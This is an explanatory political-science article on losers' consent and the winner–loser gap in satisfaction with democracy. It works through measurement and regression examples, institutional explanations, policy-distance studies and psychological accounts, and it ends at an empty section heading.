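# Losers' consent and the winner–loser gap in satisfaction with democracy

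## What losers' consent means and how the gap is measured

Losers' consent is the willingness of those who lost a vote to accept the result and the winners' right to govern. Political scientists study it mainly through the survey finding that people who voted for a party that ends up in opposition are on average less satisfied with how democracy works in their country than people who voted for a party that enters government. This difference is called the winner–loser gap. Researchers have found it in old and new democracies and under very different electoral rules, and Bäckström (2025), in *Sore losers on election night*, ranks it among the most robust findings in political science.

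A voter can be dissatisfied with how democracy is working and still consent to the new government, obeying its laws, paying its taxes and waiting for the next election. Much of the research nevertheless measures satisfaction to learn about consent, partly because the satisfaction question appears in so many surveys that researchers can compare dozens of countries over decades.

### Why democracy needs the losers

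Winners can more easily support an electoral procedure that has just given them what they wanted than losers can respect it despite disliking the outcome. Nadeau and Blais (1993) argued in *Accepting the Election Outcome* that electoral democracy is viable only if a substantial proportion of losers respect the procedure.

Their case was the Canadian federal election of November 1988, which centred on a free trade agreement with the United States. The Liberals used their majority in the Senate, Canada's unelected upper house, to delay the legislation until an election, and the Conservative prime minister called one. In the last week of the campaign, slightly more Canadians opposed the agreement than supported it (45% to 42%), yet the Conservatives won. Interviewers then asked whether the Canadian people had, as a result of the election, given the government the right to implement the agreement.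 According to *Emotions, Cognitions and Moderation*, a later study of losers in the 2016 Brexit referendum, 93% of the winners and 58% of the losers said yes.

Losers who answered no had not necessarily turned against democracy. *Accepting the Election Outcome* notes that some may have thought a referendum should settle such an issue, or may have disliked the first-past-the-post rule, under which the candidate with the most votes in each district wins its seat. Acceptance also rose with participation, from 42% among the least active respondents to 61% among the most active. These figures must describe losers, since they fit the losers' total and are far below the winners'. The survey measured acceptance only once, after the election, so it cannot show whether taking part made people more accepting or whether accepting people were more willing to take part.

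The Canadian question covers only part of what consent requires. In *Winners' Restraint or Affective Majoritarianism*, Tomic, Ferrer and colleagues (2026) define consent as accepting the result, recognizing the new government's right to carry out the policies it thinks appropriate, and abiding by those policies. At the other extreme, losers refuse to let power change hands, or revolt, as did the crowds that stormed the United States Capitol in 2021 and the Brazilian Congress in 2023. The counterpart of losers' consent is winners' restraint, the willingness of winners to accept limits on what their side may do with power. Losers have less to fear from a government whose own voters would object if it mistreated the opposition.

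Twelve years after the Canadian article, *Losers' Consent* (Anderson, Blais, Bowler, Donovan and Listhaug 2005) organized the field. It starts from the observation that elections create inequality by design, since some must lose for others to win. Anderson and his coauthors argue that losing leaves people ambivalent about political authorities, and that a regime whose losers withhold consent may not survive. They find that the gap varies in size and is absent in some places, because how losers respond depends on who they are and on the political environment, including the institutions that determine how much losers stand to lose. One part of the book compares 18 old democracies with 15 post-Communist countries, using the European Values Study of 1999–2000. Losers there scored lower than winners on every dimension of political support, including belief in the core principles of democracy,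 according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo's project page, *Losers' Consent*.

### Specific and diffuse support

"Support" in that sentence covers very different attitudes, which are usually sorted using a distinction that the political scientist David Easton set out in a 1965 book and revisited in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975). Specific support depends on current leaders, policies and results, so it moves with elections and events. Diffuse support attaches to the system or its principles and outlasts any one government. Easton compared it to a reservoir of goodwill that lets citizens be angry at a government for years without giving up on the regime. This is the theoretical reason to expect that democracy can survive disappointed losers. In *The Underlying Structure of Political Support*, Menzner and Schweizer (2026) tested the idea with 29 waves of a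 German panel survey, which interviewed the same people repeatedly between 2016 and 2024. Specific support did fluctuate more. But the eight attitudes they tracked lined up along a single scale from more specific to more diffuse, instead of forming two separate kinds, and they found only weak evidence that stored goodwill protects diffuse support when specific support falls. The result comes from one country, but it is a reason to treat the two terms as the ends of a range.

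Satisfaction with democracy falls somewhere in the middle of this range, between support for the current government and support for the principle of democracy. Researchers disagree about how well the question separates the two.

### The question and the calculation

Interviewers ask respondents how satisfied or dissatisfied they are with the way democracy works in their country. Most surveys offer four answers: very satisfied, fairly satisfied, not very satisfied, and not at all satisfied. The European Social Survey and the World Values Survey use longer numerical scales. Single-country studies vary; the Brexit study, for instance, used a five-point scale.

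To compare these, researchers rescale every answer to run from 0 to 1:

rescaled answer = (answer − lowest possible answer) ÷ (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

With four answers numbered 1 to 4, where 4 is "very satisfied", the rescaled values are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. The formula treats the steps between answers as equal. It also equates "fairly satisfied" with a little under 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, though respondents may not think of it that way.

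Researchers then sort voters, usually counting those who voted for a party that entered the government after the election as winners and those who voted for any other party as losers. This rule is contentious when parties govern in coalition. The gap is the winners' mean satisfaction minus the losers' mean satisfaction. The numbers below are invented.

| Invented data | Very satisfied | Fairly satisfied | Not very satisfied | Not at all satisfied | Mean, 0–1 |
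|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 winners | 20 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 0.60 |
| 100 losers | 10 | 35 | 35 | 20 | 0.45 |

The gap here is 0.15, or 15% of the length of the scale. Some researchers prefer to combine the two satisfied answers and compare percentages. By that method, 70% of the winners and 45% of the losers are satisfied, so the same answers give a gap of 25 percentage points. Readers comparing gaps between studies have to check which measure each study uses.

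A raw difference in means can mislead, because winners and losers may differ in other ways that affect satisfaction. Researchers therefore estimate the gap by regression, a method for finding how an outcome varies with one characteristic while others stay constant. In its simplest form:

satisfaction = α + β × winner + error

Here "winner" is 1 for winners and 0 for losers. In the invented data, α is 0.45, the losers' mean, and β is 0.15, the gap from the table. Suppose that graduates are more satisfied than other people by 0.10, whether they won or lost, and that 60 of the 100 winners but only 30 of the 100 losers are graduates. The winners' extra 30 graduates raise their mean by 0.03 for a reason unconnected with the election. Once the equation includes a term for education, β falls to 0.12, the difference between a winner and a loser with the same schooling. That remaining difference may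 still not be caused by winning, since no survey records every other way the two groups differ.

Dawson (2026), in *The development of the winner-loser gap*, applied this method on the largest scale so far, to 1.24 million answers from 92 democracies between 1995 and 2024. His data on respondents included age, gender and education. He estimated β separately for each year and found that the gap almost doubled over the three decades.

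### When the interviews take place

Answers to the satisfaction question also depend on how recently the country has voted. The Comparative Study of Electoral Systems (CSES) is a common set of questions that national election studies add to their own, so its interviews directly follow an election. It is the only one of Dawson's seven sources timed this way. Interviews for the European Social Survey, the World Values Survey, the AmericasBarometer of the Latin American Public Opinion Project, and regional barometers such as the Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro may take place at any point between two elections.

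Elections temporarily raise satisfaction across the electorate, which may affect comparisons between countries. Van der Meer and Kern (2019), in *Consensualism, Democratic Satisfaction, Political Trust and the Winner-Loser Gap*, reviewed two decades of research on whether power-sharing institutions make citizens more satisfied, and found that the answer varied with the data set. Studies using the CSES tended to find no benefit or even lower satisfaction, while evidence from other surveys was generally more favorable. They suspect that people judge the political system differently at election time than between elections.

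The effect on the gap is harder to predict. Dawson assumes that the gap may be especially wide just after an election, when emotions are strong, and counts it as an advantage that most of his interviews took place at other times. Bäckström's results complicate this assumption. He traced satisfaction by interview date in 21 European Social Survey samples whose interviews happened to overlap with the announcement of an election result. Winners who were interested in politics became more satisfied by the next day. But where the government changed hands, the new gap took a few weeks to form, and traces of the old one remained in the meantime. Interviews from the first days after such an election would therefore reflect a mixture of the old and new gaps, and would understate the gap that later develops.

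### Majoritarian and consensual systems

The size of the gap also varies between countries, and the explanation researchers have studied longest is institutional. Majoritarian systems concentrate power in the largest party, typically through single-member districts and one-party government. Consensual systems spread power among parties, typically through proportional representation and coalitions. Arend Lijphart drew this contrast in *Patterns of Democracy* (1999), which compared 36 countries on ten indicators grouped into two dimensions. The executives-parties dimension measures how far parties share power, based on whether one party or a coalition holds the cabinet, whether the cabinet dominates the legislature, how many parties matter, how proportional elections are, and whether interest groups compete freely or bargain in a coordinated way. Countries fall along a continuum, with the United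 Kingdom near the majoritarian end and the Netherlands toward the consensual one. The federal-unitary dimension measures how power is divided between levels and branches of government, and studies of satisfaction have paid it little attention. Lijphart also used the gap to judge democracies, because he thought its size was a more sensitive measure of how broadly satisfaction extends than the share of citizens who say they are satisfied.

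Most studies after Lijphart have concentrated on one of his indicators, disproportionality, the mismatch between parties' shares of votes and their shares of seats. The standard measure is the Gallagher index, after the political scientist Michael Gallagher:

index = √( ½ × Σ (vᵢ − sᵢ)² )

The mismatch between votes and seats is calculated by taking the difference between each party's percentage of the votes and its percentage of the seats, squaring these differences, adding them up, halving the sum and taking the square root. Zero means that every party's share of the seats equals its share of the votes. Squaring makes a few large mismatches count for more than many small ones.

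In an invented election, three parties win 45%, 35% and 20% of the votes and 60%, 35% and 5% of the seats. The differences between vote share and seat share are −15, 0 and 15. Their squares add up to 450, half of that is 225, and the index is the square root, 15. If the seats had been split 46%, 35% and 19%, the index would be 1.

Real elections can differ this much. In the 2015 British general election, the United Kingdom Independence Party won 12.6% of the votes but less than 0.2% of the seats. That shortfall alone would bring the index to nearly 9, whatever the other parties' results. Van der Meer and Kern compare the party with the Dutch Freedom Party, which won 13.1% of the votes and 13.3% of the seats in 2017. Neither party entered government, so the usual rule counts both parties' voters as losers, but the Dutch voters had a sizeable group in parliament to represent them.

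### Five views of the gap

The literature offers five views of the winner–loser gap. According to the oldest, people find defeat easier to accept where institutions leave them a share of power. A second view attributes lower satisfaction to the distance between a voter's preferences and the government's program, and some losers are quite close to the government that beat them. Psychological accounts trace the gap to party attachment and to the elation and anger that follow a result. Scholars who stress the quality of government argue that losers have less reason to worry about who is in office when courts and officials treat everyone fairly and the state works well. The fifth view is more about the gap's consequences than its causes. Its defenders argue that dissatisfied losers mostly go on accepting the rules of democracy, so even a wide gap need not mean that consent is failing.

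## The view that sharing power makes defeat easier to accept

The oldest explanation of the winner–loser gap is that the more voters lose when their side is defeated, the more their satisfaction with democracy falls. In a majoritarian system the winners can carry out most of their program, whereas power-sharing leaves the losers some influence between elections. Lijphart identified which institutions share power, and Anderson and Guillory (1997), in *Political Institutions and Satisfaction with Democracy*, tested whether losers are more satisfied under them.

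### What losers keep

Lijphart (2012) derives the contrast between majoritarian and consensual systems from the definition of democracy as government by the people and, as Abraham Lincoln added, for the people. He takes "for the people" to mean in accordance with their preferences. When people disagree, that definition does not settle whose preferences should count. A majoritarian would follow the majority, while a supporter of consensual institutions wants government to answer to as many people as possible. In an essay on majority rule, Lijphart objects that people equate democracy with majority rule so readily that they hardly consider the consensual model seriously.

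The practical argument is that voters whose party loses still have some say in decisions. A party that stays out of government may, like the Dutch Freedom Party in 2017, have a share of the seats that matches its share of the votes. Its members can speak for its voters in parliament and sit on committees, where they can try to amend bills before the final vote. The government may also need the agreement of a second chamber in which the party has some influence. Political scientists call places where opponents can block a decision "veto points".

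Coalition politics also helps the losing voter. Van der Meer and Kern explain that government and opposition parties in consensual systems have a reason to compromise, because each may need the other in a future coalition. Voters in these systems may also feel close to several parties, so at least one governing party is more likely to hold views near their own. Farrer and Zingher (2018), in *A global analysis of how losing an election affects voter satisfaction*, add that proportional systems usually offer a wider choice of parties, so voters far from the center can support one they sincerely prefer and may therefore be more satisfied even when it loses. They note that Lijphart worries most about divided societies, where majoritarian institutions raise the stakes by making the consequences of winning and losing so different.

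Dawson, crediting Anderson and Guillory, writes that winners expect more from political decisions than losers do because the governing party shares their ideology or directs benefits to them. If that is why the gap exists, sharing power should make losers more satisfied, because they get more of what they want, and winners less satisfied, because they have to give some of it up.

### The 1997 study

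Anderson and Guillory combined survey answers from eleven European democracies with each country's score on Lijphart's index. The answers came from the October and November 1990 Eurobarometer, a regular survey of European Community member states. According to Farrer and Zingher, Anderson and Guillory counted people as losers if they identified with a party that did not form the government, which is slightly different from asking how they had voted.

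Anderson and Guillory found that losers were less satisfied with democracy than winners, but that losers in more consensual systems were more satisfied than losers in majoritarian ones. Winners, by contrast, tended to be more satisfied the closer a country came to pure majoritarian government.

In more consensual countries, losers are more satisfied and winners are less satisfied, as the power-sharing argument predicts. If these countries simply happened to be richer or better run, one would expect both groups to be more satisfied. But the index has only eleven values, one for each country, so even with many respondents, one or two unusual countries could have a large influence on the result. A single survey also cannot show what happens when a country changes its institutions.

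In regression terms, the claim is that institutions change the effect of winning. Researchers usually express such a claim with an interaction term, which multiplies two characteristics together:

satisfaction = α + β × winner + γ × consensual + δ × (winner × consensual) + error

Let "consensual" be 0 in a fully majoritarian system and 1 in a fully consensual one. Then α is the losers' mean in the majoritarian system and β is the gap there. Moving to the consensual system changes losers' satisfaction by γ, winners' satisfaction by γ + δ, and the gap by δ. The 1997 findings correspond to a positive γ and a δ so negative that γ + δ is below zero. Invented numbers show how this works:

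| Invented data | Winners | Losers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majoritarian system | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Consensual system | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Here γ is 0.05 and δ is −0.15. On a 100-point scale, the gap shrinks by 15 points, but losers gain only 5. The other 10 points come from winners, who are less satisfied than winners in the majoritarian system. The gap can also shrink without losers being any more satisfied. If winners in the consensual system scored 0.55 and losers 0.50, the gap would still be 5 points, but losers would be as satisfied as they are under majoritarian rule.

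Average satisfaction need not rise either. Suppose that the governing party in the majoritarian system has the support of 40% of voters, and that a broad coalition in the consensual system has the support of 60%. With the numbers in the table, the averages are:

majoritarian: 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.58

consensual: 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.58

A supporter of power-sharing could still prefer the consensual system, arguing that democracy depends most on the consent of its least satisfied voters, who are slightly more satisfied there. But that argument depends on how satisfied losers are, which cannot be inferred from the winner–loser gap alone.

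### Lijphart's estimates

In the 1999 edition of *Patterns of Democracy*, Lijphart drew on Anderson and Guillory to conclude that the winner–loser gap was more than 16 percentage points smaller in the typical consensus democracy than in the typical majoritarian one. He also concluded, from Hans-Dieter Klingemann's analysis of surveys, that citizens of consensus democracies were about 17 points more satisfied overall. Van der Meer and Kern point out that this discussion takes up little more than a page and a half of the book, although dozens of articles have since followed it up.

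The two figures are hard to reconcile with the finding that winners prefer majoritarian systems. If the gap shrinks by 16 points and winners become no more satisfied, losers can gain at most 16 points. In an electorate split evenly between winners and losers, the average can then rise by at most 8 points, less than half of the 17 that Lijphart reported. The figures come from different surveys and may describe different countries and years, so they should not be read as two measurements of the same improvement.

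The later edition is more cautious. Lijphart (2012), in *The Quality of Democracy and a “Kinder, Gentler” Democracy*, repeated the comparison of overall satisfaction and left out the one between winners and losers. He held constant each country's economic development and population, and used two sets of surveys:

| Surveys | Countries | Coefficient | Typical difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
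| 1995–96 | 17 | 6.537 | about 13 |
| 2005–7 | 19 | 3.888 | about 8 |

The last column doubles the coefficient, as Lijphart does when he compares the average consensus democracy with the average majoritarian one. Both estimates favor consensus democracy, but they are significant only at the 10% level, the weakest of the three he uses. He also used a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference only in the direction he expected. Neither estimate would be significant in a two-tailed test at the same level. The first estimate also leaves out Italy, where only 19% of respondents were satisfied in 1995, shortly after a drastic electoral reform. With Italy included, it is not significant even at the 10% level.

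The later surveys asked how democratically the country was being governed, on a scale from 1 to 10, rather than asking about satisfaction directly. Lijphart counted answers from 8 to 10 as satisfied. By that measure, 74.1% of Norwegians were satisfied, but only 30.1% of the Dutch, slightly fewer than the British at 33.3%. Lijphart warns against relying heavily on so few countries. He also argues, reasonably, that similar results from different questions, asked ten years apart in partly different sets of countries, are more persuasive than either result alone.

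### Which institutions matter

An index that combines many institutions cannot show which of them reassure losers. The institutions chapter of *Losers' Consent*, the 2005 book by Anderson and his coauthors, examines them separately. Farrer and Zingher reprint its main regression, which used answers from 11,815 people in the 15 EU member states in 1999. Satisfaction ranged from 1 to 4, and electoral systems had four grades, from closed-list proportional representation, in which voters choose among parties' fixed lists of candidates, to first-past-the-post.

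Losers in the older democracies scored 0.14 lower on satisfaction than winners with similar characteristics. Each step toward first-past-the-post lowered satisfaction by 0.02, so the total difference between the most proportional and the most majoritarian rules was 0.06, less than half the effect of losing. Federalism made practically no difference, with a coefficient of −0.001. That agrees with Lijphart, who found no effects worth reporting for the federal-unitary dimension of his index.

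These coefficients concern satisfaction in general. To study the gap, Anderson and his coauthors divided respondents into four groups by their country's electoral system and estimated the effect of losing in each. They concluded that greater proportionality "does help alleviate the impact of losing." Farrer and Zingher liken this to the procedure in the 1997 study, but prefer an interaction term, which tests the difference between systems within a single model. When they repeated the analysis in other parts of the world, the European result did not hold consistently.

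According to van der Meer and Kern, the book also found that federalism and the number of veto players affect how losers respond. Veto players are people or bodies whose agreement a government needs to change policy, such as a coalition partner or a second chamber. A government that must get agreement from more veto players can do less to its opponents, and a party that loses nationally in a federation may still govern a region. If federalism narrows the gap but leaves average satisfaction unchanged, losers gain roughly as much satisfaction as winners lose, as in the 1997 findings. Anderson and his coauthors concluded that individual institutions matter as well as combinations of them. Researchers have since disagreed most about proportionality, which had only a small association with overall satisfaction in the book's regression.

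### The case for clear responsibility

Defenders of majoritarian government can accept that losing an election is worse under that system, but they argue that voters also have a better way to reverse a defeat. When one party governs alone, everyone knows whom to blame for a bad decision, and voters can remove the whole government at the next election, which this literature often calls "throwing the rascals out." Van der Meer and Kern connect this to trust, arguing that people have more reason to trust politicians they can dismiss. Losers in such a system have little influence after a defeat, but their party may govern alone after the next election.

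Coalitions can take this remedy away, because several parties share the responsibility and can blame one another, and a party that loses votes may stay in office by finding new partners. The party with the most votes can also be left out of government. In the Netherlands, Labour was the largest party after the elections of 1977 and 1982, but Christian Democrats and Conservatives formed the government. Coalition bargaining offers a small party's voters some hope, but it can also make a large party's voters feel that the election decided very little.

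Lijphart agrees that the accountability argument holds where two parties take nearly all the votes. But he replies that majoritarian rules often protect the government from the voters where third parties are significant. In 2005, 64.8% of British voters chose a party other than Labour, yet Labour stayed in power. According to Lijphart, every British government re-elected since 1945 has had a majority of voters against it. He adds that governments change more often in consensus democracies because their cabinets don't last as long. This second reply is weaker because, as he concedes, such changes tend to be partial. Voters who want a particular party out of office gain nothing when it only changes coalition partners.

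Survey evidence does not clearly favor either side. In a 2008 study that van der Meer and Kern review, Kees Aarts and Jacques Thomassen found that people in majoritarian systems viewed accountability less favorably than people in proportional ones, contrary to the theory. Yet overall satisfaction in their data was lower in consensual systems. David Sanders and his coauthors found in 2014 that proportional elections and clear responsibility each raise satisfaction. Since proportional elections often lead to coalitions, which make responsibility less clear, the two benefits may partly cancel out.

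In 1968, long before he recommended consensus democracy for general use, Lijphart warned that if political leaders in culturally homogeneous societies all cooperated, the lack of opposition within the system would produce opposition to the system itself. If every established party shares in governing, voters who dislike the government can turn only to parties hostile to the established order. Andeweg, in *Lijphart versus Lijphart*, finds more support for this warning than for the later recommendation. In a 2006 study of confidence in parliaments, Pedro Magalhães found that proportional elections and power-sharing in the legislature seemed to reduce disaffection, but that the benefit may disappear if cooperation between parties becomes collusion that prevents a change of the parties in government. He also saw a risk in strong second chambers and constitutional courts, whose vetoes are among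 the protections that the 2005 book expected to reassure losers.

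## The view that policy distance matters more than losing

If power-sharing reassures losers by giving them more of the policies they want, researchers can skip institutions and directly measure how far each voter's views are from the government's. On this view, voters judge democracy largely by that distance, and losing lowers satisfaction mainly because it usually puts people in office who want different policies. A winner whose party governs with ideologically distant partners may therefore have more to complain about than a loser who agrees with the new government.

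In Bäckström's economic framing, greater policy distance raises the cost of supporting the political system. Dawson adds that winners keep gaining after the election, as the government enacts policies they like.

### Measuring the distance

The spatial model places voters and parties on one scale, usually from 0 (left) to 10 (right). A party governing alone gives the government its own position. For a coalition, researchers often take the mean position of the governing parties, weighted by their seats:

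government's position = Σ (seatsⱼ × positionⱼ) ÷ Σ seatsⱼ

distance = | voter's position − government's position |

Suppose a party at 4 with 60 seats governs with a party at 8 with 40 seats. The government's position is (60 × 4 + 40 × 8) ÷ 100 = 5.6. A voter at 9 who chose the party at 8 is a winner but is 3.4 points from the government, while a voter at 6 who chose an opposition party is a loser but is only 0.4 points away. If satisfaction depends on distance, the loser should be more satisfied than the winner.

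Weighting by seats assumes that a larger party gets more of what it wants. Other measures make other assumptions, and they can even reverse the order of the two voters:

| Distance from | Winner at 9 | Loser at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Seat-weighted mean (5.6) | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Simple mean (6) | 3 | 0 |
| Nearest governing party | 1 | 2 |

The first two measures suit a voter who cares about the cabinet's compromise, and the last suits one who cares most about having one like-minded party in the cabinet. None of them measures what the government does. For example, if the party at 8 controlled economic policy completely and had no say over anything else, no actual policy would be at 5.6.

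The model also predicts which governments will satisfy the most people. If five voters are at 1, 4, 5, 6 and 9, their distances from a government at 5 add up to 10 points, and their distances from a government at 7 add up to 14. The total is always smallest at the middle voter's position. A later book by Curini, Jou and Memoli covers 180,000 respondents in 46 countries. According to an endorsement on the publisher's page, they found that people are most satisfied under centrist governments.

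### Distant winners and former winners

In an earlier study, *Satisfaction with democracy and the winner/loser debate*, Curini, Jou and Memoli (2012) looked for differences among winners and among losers, using CSES surveys from 31 countries. They recorded whether each respondent had voted for the winning side at the latest election and at the one before, and how far the respondent was from the current cabinet on the left–right scale. Their statistical model treated the answers about satisfaction as ranked but not necessarily evenly spaced, and accounted for how people in the same country tend to resemble one another.

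Winning both times made people more satisfied only if they were very close to the government. This is the study's best evidence for the policy view, because it suggests that a second victory does little to satisfy voters who disagree with the resulting government. In *Winners and Losers Reconsidered*, Leiter, Clark and Clark interpret the study as showing that closeness matters for losers too.

Among people who had just lost an election, those who had won the previous one were less dissatisfied. This fits the policy view less well, because distance from the present government cannot explain a difference between two losers who are equally far from it. Some of the former winners' preferred policies may still be in force, or their party's recent time in office may make another term seem likely. Voters seem to take more than one government into account, which matters most for people whose party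 never wins.

Curini and colleagues obtained the same main results when they measured distance using a simple average of the cabinet parties' positions, squared distances, which give more weight to large disagreements, or experts' placements of the parties. Their voting data are less reliable because they depend on respondents' memories. In the surveys, 49% of respondents said they had voted for a governing party at the latest election, but only 45.9% of voters had done so. If some people who like the government wrongly remember having voted for it, the data will overstate how satisfied winners are.

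### Closeness to the government in other studies

Political scientists call the match between citizens' preferences and the government's position "ideological congruence". Kim (2009), in *Cross-National Analyses of Satisfaction with Democracy and Ideological Congruence*, combined CSES surveys with data from party manifestos and found that satisfaction with democracy rises with congruence. Manifestos show what parties promised, so this measure does not depend on voters' impressions of the parties.

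Voters could value congruence because they want government to represent the public as a whole, or because they want it to agree with them personally. Mayne and Hakhverdian (2017), in *Ideological Congruence and Citizen Satisfaction*, compared the two in 25 advanced democracies. People were more satisfied when the government was close to their own position, especially if they were politically sophisticated, but its closeness to the public in general made no difference. A loser is therefore unlikely to take much comfort from a government that represents most other people well.

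A single left–right scale may miss disagreements that matter to voters. In *The Danish effect*, Stecker and Tausendpfund (2016) also measured distance on redistribution, European integration, same-sex marriage, immigration and environmental protection. They matched 45,002 European Social Survey respondents with 31 governments in 15 countries, using experts' ratings of party positions. Distance from the government lowered satisfaction most clearly on the left–right scale, redistribution and European integration. Its effects on the other three issues were smaller and less certain. Disagreement lowered satisfaction more among people with a strong interest in politics.

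Even complete disagreement had only a moderate effect. Someone entirely opposed to European integration, facing a government entirely in favor of it, would be about 9 points less satisfied on a scale from 0 to 100. If the effect is proportional to distance, moving 3 points on a 10-point scale would change satisfaction by less than 3 points out of 100. Disagreements on several issues can add up, but people's view of the economy had a much stronger effect than policy distance. Stecker and Tausendpfund warn that their estimates of government positions are only the best available guess, since no comparable data exist on the policies governments actually pursue.

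The effect of distance may depend on institutions. Tsai and Tan (2022), in *Ideological Congruence and Satisfaction with Democracy*, studied Australia and New Zealand and concluded that closeness matters most in a system that prioritizes representation. So proportional rules may bring a government closer to more voters but also make voters mind more when it is far from them. With only two countries, however, many other differences between them could explain the result.

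### What remains when distance is held constant

None of this shows that distance matters more than losing. People tend to vote for parties near them, so winners are usually closer to the government than losers are, and either difference could explain why they are more satisfied. To separate the two, researchers add distance to the basic regression for the gap:

satisfaction = α + β × winner − λ × distance + error

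Here β is the difference between a winner and a loser who are equally far from the government, and λ is the satisfaction lost with each point of distance. The whole gap is then:

gap = β + λ × (losers' mean distance − winners' mean distance)

If losing lowers satisfaction only by increasing policy distance, β should be zero, even though losing would still lower satisfaction.

Hobolt, Hoerner and Rodon (2021), in *Having a Say or Getting Your Way*, come close to this test. They used CSES surveys in which respondents placed themselves and the parties on the left–right scale, and measured satisfaction from 1 to 4. Across 78,114 respondents in 79 elections, people who had voted for a governing party were still 0.08 points more satisfied when distance from the nearest governing party was held constant. The standard error is 0.03, so the true difference is plausibly between about 0.02 and 0.14.

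Each point of distance from the nearest governing party lowered satisfaction by 0.03. Voting for a governing party raised satisfaction about as much as being 2.7 points closer to such a party. For distance to contribute as much to the gap as winning does, losers would have to be about 2.7 points farther away than winners on average. That seems unlikely, because the average distance in the whole sample was only 1.67.

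A second comparison suggests that distance from the governing parties explains roughly a quarter of the gap between winners and losers. When Hobolt and colleagues controlled for distance from the nearest party, whether or not it was in government, the gap was 0.11. When they controlled for distance from the nearest governing party instead, it was 0.08. The estimate is approximate because the samples differ slightly and the figures are rounded, but distance leaves most of the gap unexplained.

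They also found that, after taking account of how people had voted, closeness to a mainstream opposition party was associated with about as much extra satisfaction as closeness to a governing party. This raises doubts about what distance measures, because closeness to the opposition should matter much less if voters are judging the current government's policies. Voters close to a mainstream opposition party may expect it to return to office soon, or they may have moderate views and be more content with politics in general.

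Defenders of the policy view can reply that the test underestimates the effect of distance. It covers only the left–right scale, so the remaining gap may partly reflect disagreements about Europe or immigration. It also measures distance to the nearest governing party, which puts the loser at 6 in the earlier example farther away than the winner at 9. Imprecise measurement of distance can also shift some of its effect into β, because winners tend to be closer to the government.

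Evidence from Germany is harder to explain by policy distance alone. *Differentiating winners* (Singh, Karakoç and Blais 2012) used a panel survey and found that having one's party in government was the most important factor for satisfaction, which the researchers take as a sign that policy matters. But winning a regional election also raised satisfaction beyond the regional level. A regional victory does not change the national government's program, so they conclude that the experience of winning has an effect of its own.

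### Whether losing makes the government seem farther away

Most of these studies assume that policy distance exists before people judge democracy. When distance is measured from where respondents place the parties, the judgment may come first. Suppose the loser at 6, angry about the result, now places the government at 4 instead of 5.6. The distance this voter reports rises from 0.4 to 2, although neither the voter nor the government has moved. Controlling for reported distance would then attribute part of the effect of losing to policy.

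Dislike of the government can produce the same pattern even if losing has no effect. A voter who has always distrusted the governing parties may exaggerate how extreme they are and also be dissatisfied with a system that puts them in power. Bäckström notes that people tend to interpret new information in ways that protect their existing beliefs. Emotional reactions to the election result could strengthen that tendency.

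Carroll, Liao and Tang (2024), in *(Mis)perception of party congruence and satisfaction with democracy*, followed party supporters in England through ten waves of the British Election Study between 2015 and 2019, and compared where respondents placed their own party with where experts placed it. People who saw their party as farther from their own views were less satisfied with democracy, even when its distance according to the experts was the same, so perceived and actual distance are not interchangeable. They studied distance from one's own party, not from the government, and do not claim that perceptions cause dissatisfaction.

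Having experts place the parties removes one part of the problem, which is that respondents may misplace them. When Hobolt and colleagues used expert placements, each point of closeness to a governing party still went with satisfaction 0.02 to 0.03 higher, while closeness to the nearest party of any kind no longer had a clear effect. Misplacement is therefore unlikely to explain all of the result for governing parties. But respondents still place themselves, and a loyal voter may adopt the party's views after it enters government. A stronger design would record voters' own positions before the election, calculate each voter's distance from the government that later forms, and follow changes in satisfaction. Losing could not have influenced either position, though long-standing dislike of a party could still have influenced the voter's.

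Experiments can vary policy directly. In May 2017, Hobolt and colleagues showed 1,936 British adults pairs of invented candidates with randomly chosen characteristics, and asked how satisfied they would be with democracy if these were their options. Satisfaction was 0.113 lower when a candidate wanted much more immigration than when the candidate wanted much less, which is unsurprising since 69% of respondents wanted less. It was 0.049 higher when the candidate's party was likely to govern alone than when it was likely to be in opposition. Policy clearly mattered, but respondents were judging a choice and had not just lost an election. Researchers could test perceived distance after a real defeat by telling a random half of the losers where experts place the new government, and seeing whether those who learn that it is closer than they thought become more satisfied.

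Changes of coalition partner can test the policy view outside the laboratory. If the party at 4 replaces its partner at 8 with one at 2 that also has 40 seats, the government moves from 5.6 to 3.2. A voter at 5 who supports the party at 4 is a winner before and after, but the distance grows from 0.6 to 1.8, so the policy view predicts that this voter becomes less satisfied. Nemčok and Ehin (2023), in *Satisfaction with democracy after winning and losing without elections*, study a related case in Estonia, where the government changed without an election during fieldwork for the European Social Survey. Comparing interviews from before and after the change separates the effect of losing office from the effect of losing an election. To separate the effect of policy distance as well, researchers would have to compare voters whose party changed sides with voters whose party stayed in government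 with new partners.

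## The view that party attachment and emotion produce the gap

Distance from the government leaves much of the winner–loser gap unexplained, and it cannot account for the wider effect of regional victories in *Differentiating winners*. Psychological accounts start instead with how people feel about their party. Someone who has supported a party for decades can feel its defeat as a personal loss even if the new government changes very little. *Reassessing the winner-loser gap in satisfaction with democracy* divides explanations of the gap into those based on emotion and those based on expected policy gains, and notes that it is unclear which, if either, drives the gap.

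### How a defeat becomes personal

The psychological explanation is that people come to think of a party as part of who they are, as they might of a religion or a football club, so its wins and losses feel like their own. An election result then brings joy and pride to one side and anger or sadness to the other. This reaction spreads from the result to the political system, and a loser who was angry at the winning party starts to think less of democracy.

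There is good evidence that election results affect people personally. In *Election Outcomes and Individual Subjective Wellbeing in Great Britain*, Gray, Pickard and Munford used data that tracked individuals over time and found that supporting the incumbent party raises well-being. This was true of both the party in national government and the party that held the local seat, even though a single member of parliament rarely changes national policy.

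Stavrova et al. (2026) argue in *Trajectories of Psychological Outcomes During the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* that people can experience political defeat as a personal setback. They followed American voters for 20 weeks. After Donald Trump won, Democratic supporters had lower well-being and less optimism, felt less in control of their lives and more disrespected, and trusted institutions less, while Republican supporters changed in the opposite direction (Hedrih, 2026, *Trump’s 2024 victory flipped the psychological differences between liberals and conservatives*).

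It is harder to show that unhappiness about losing lowers trust in the political system. Democrats may have trusted institutions less because they expected Trump to run them badly, which they could have expected in any mood. The election result could have caused both their unhappiness and their distrust, without one causing the other.

### Emotion and motivated reasoning

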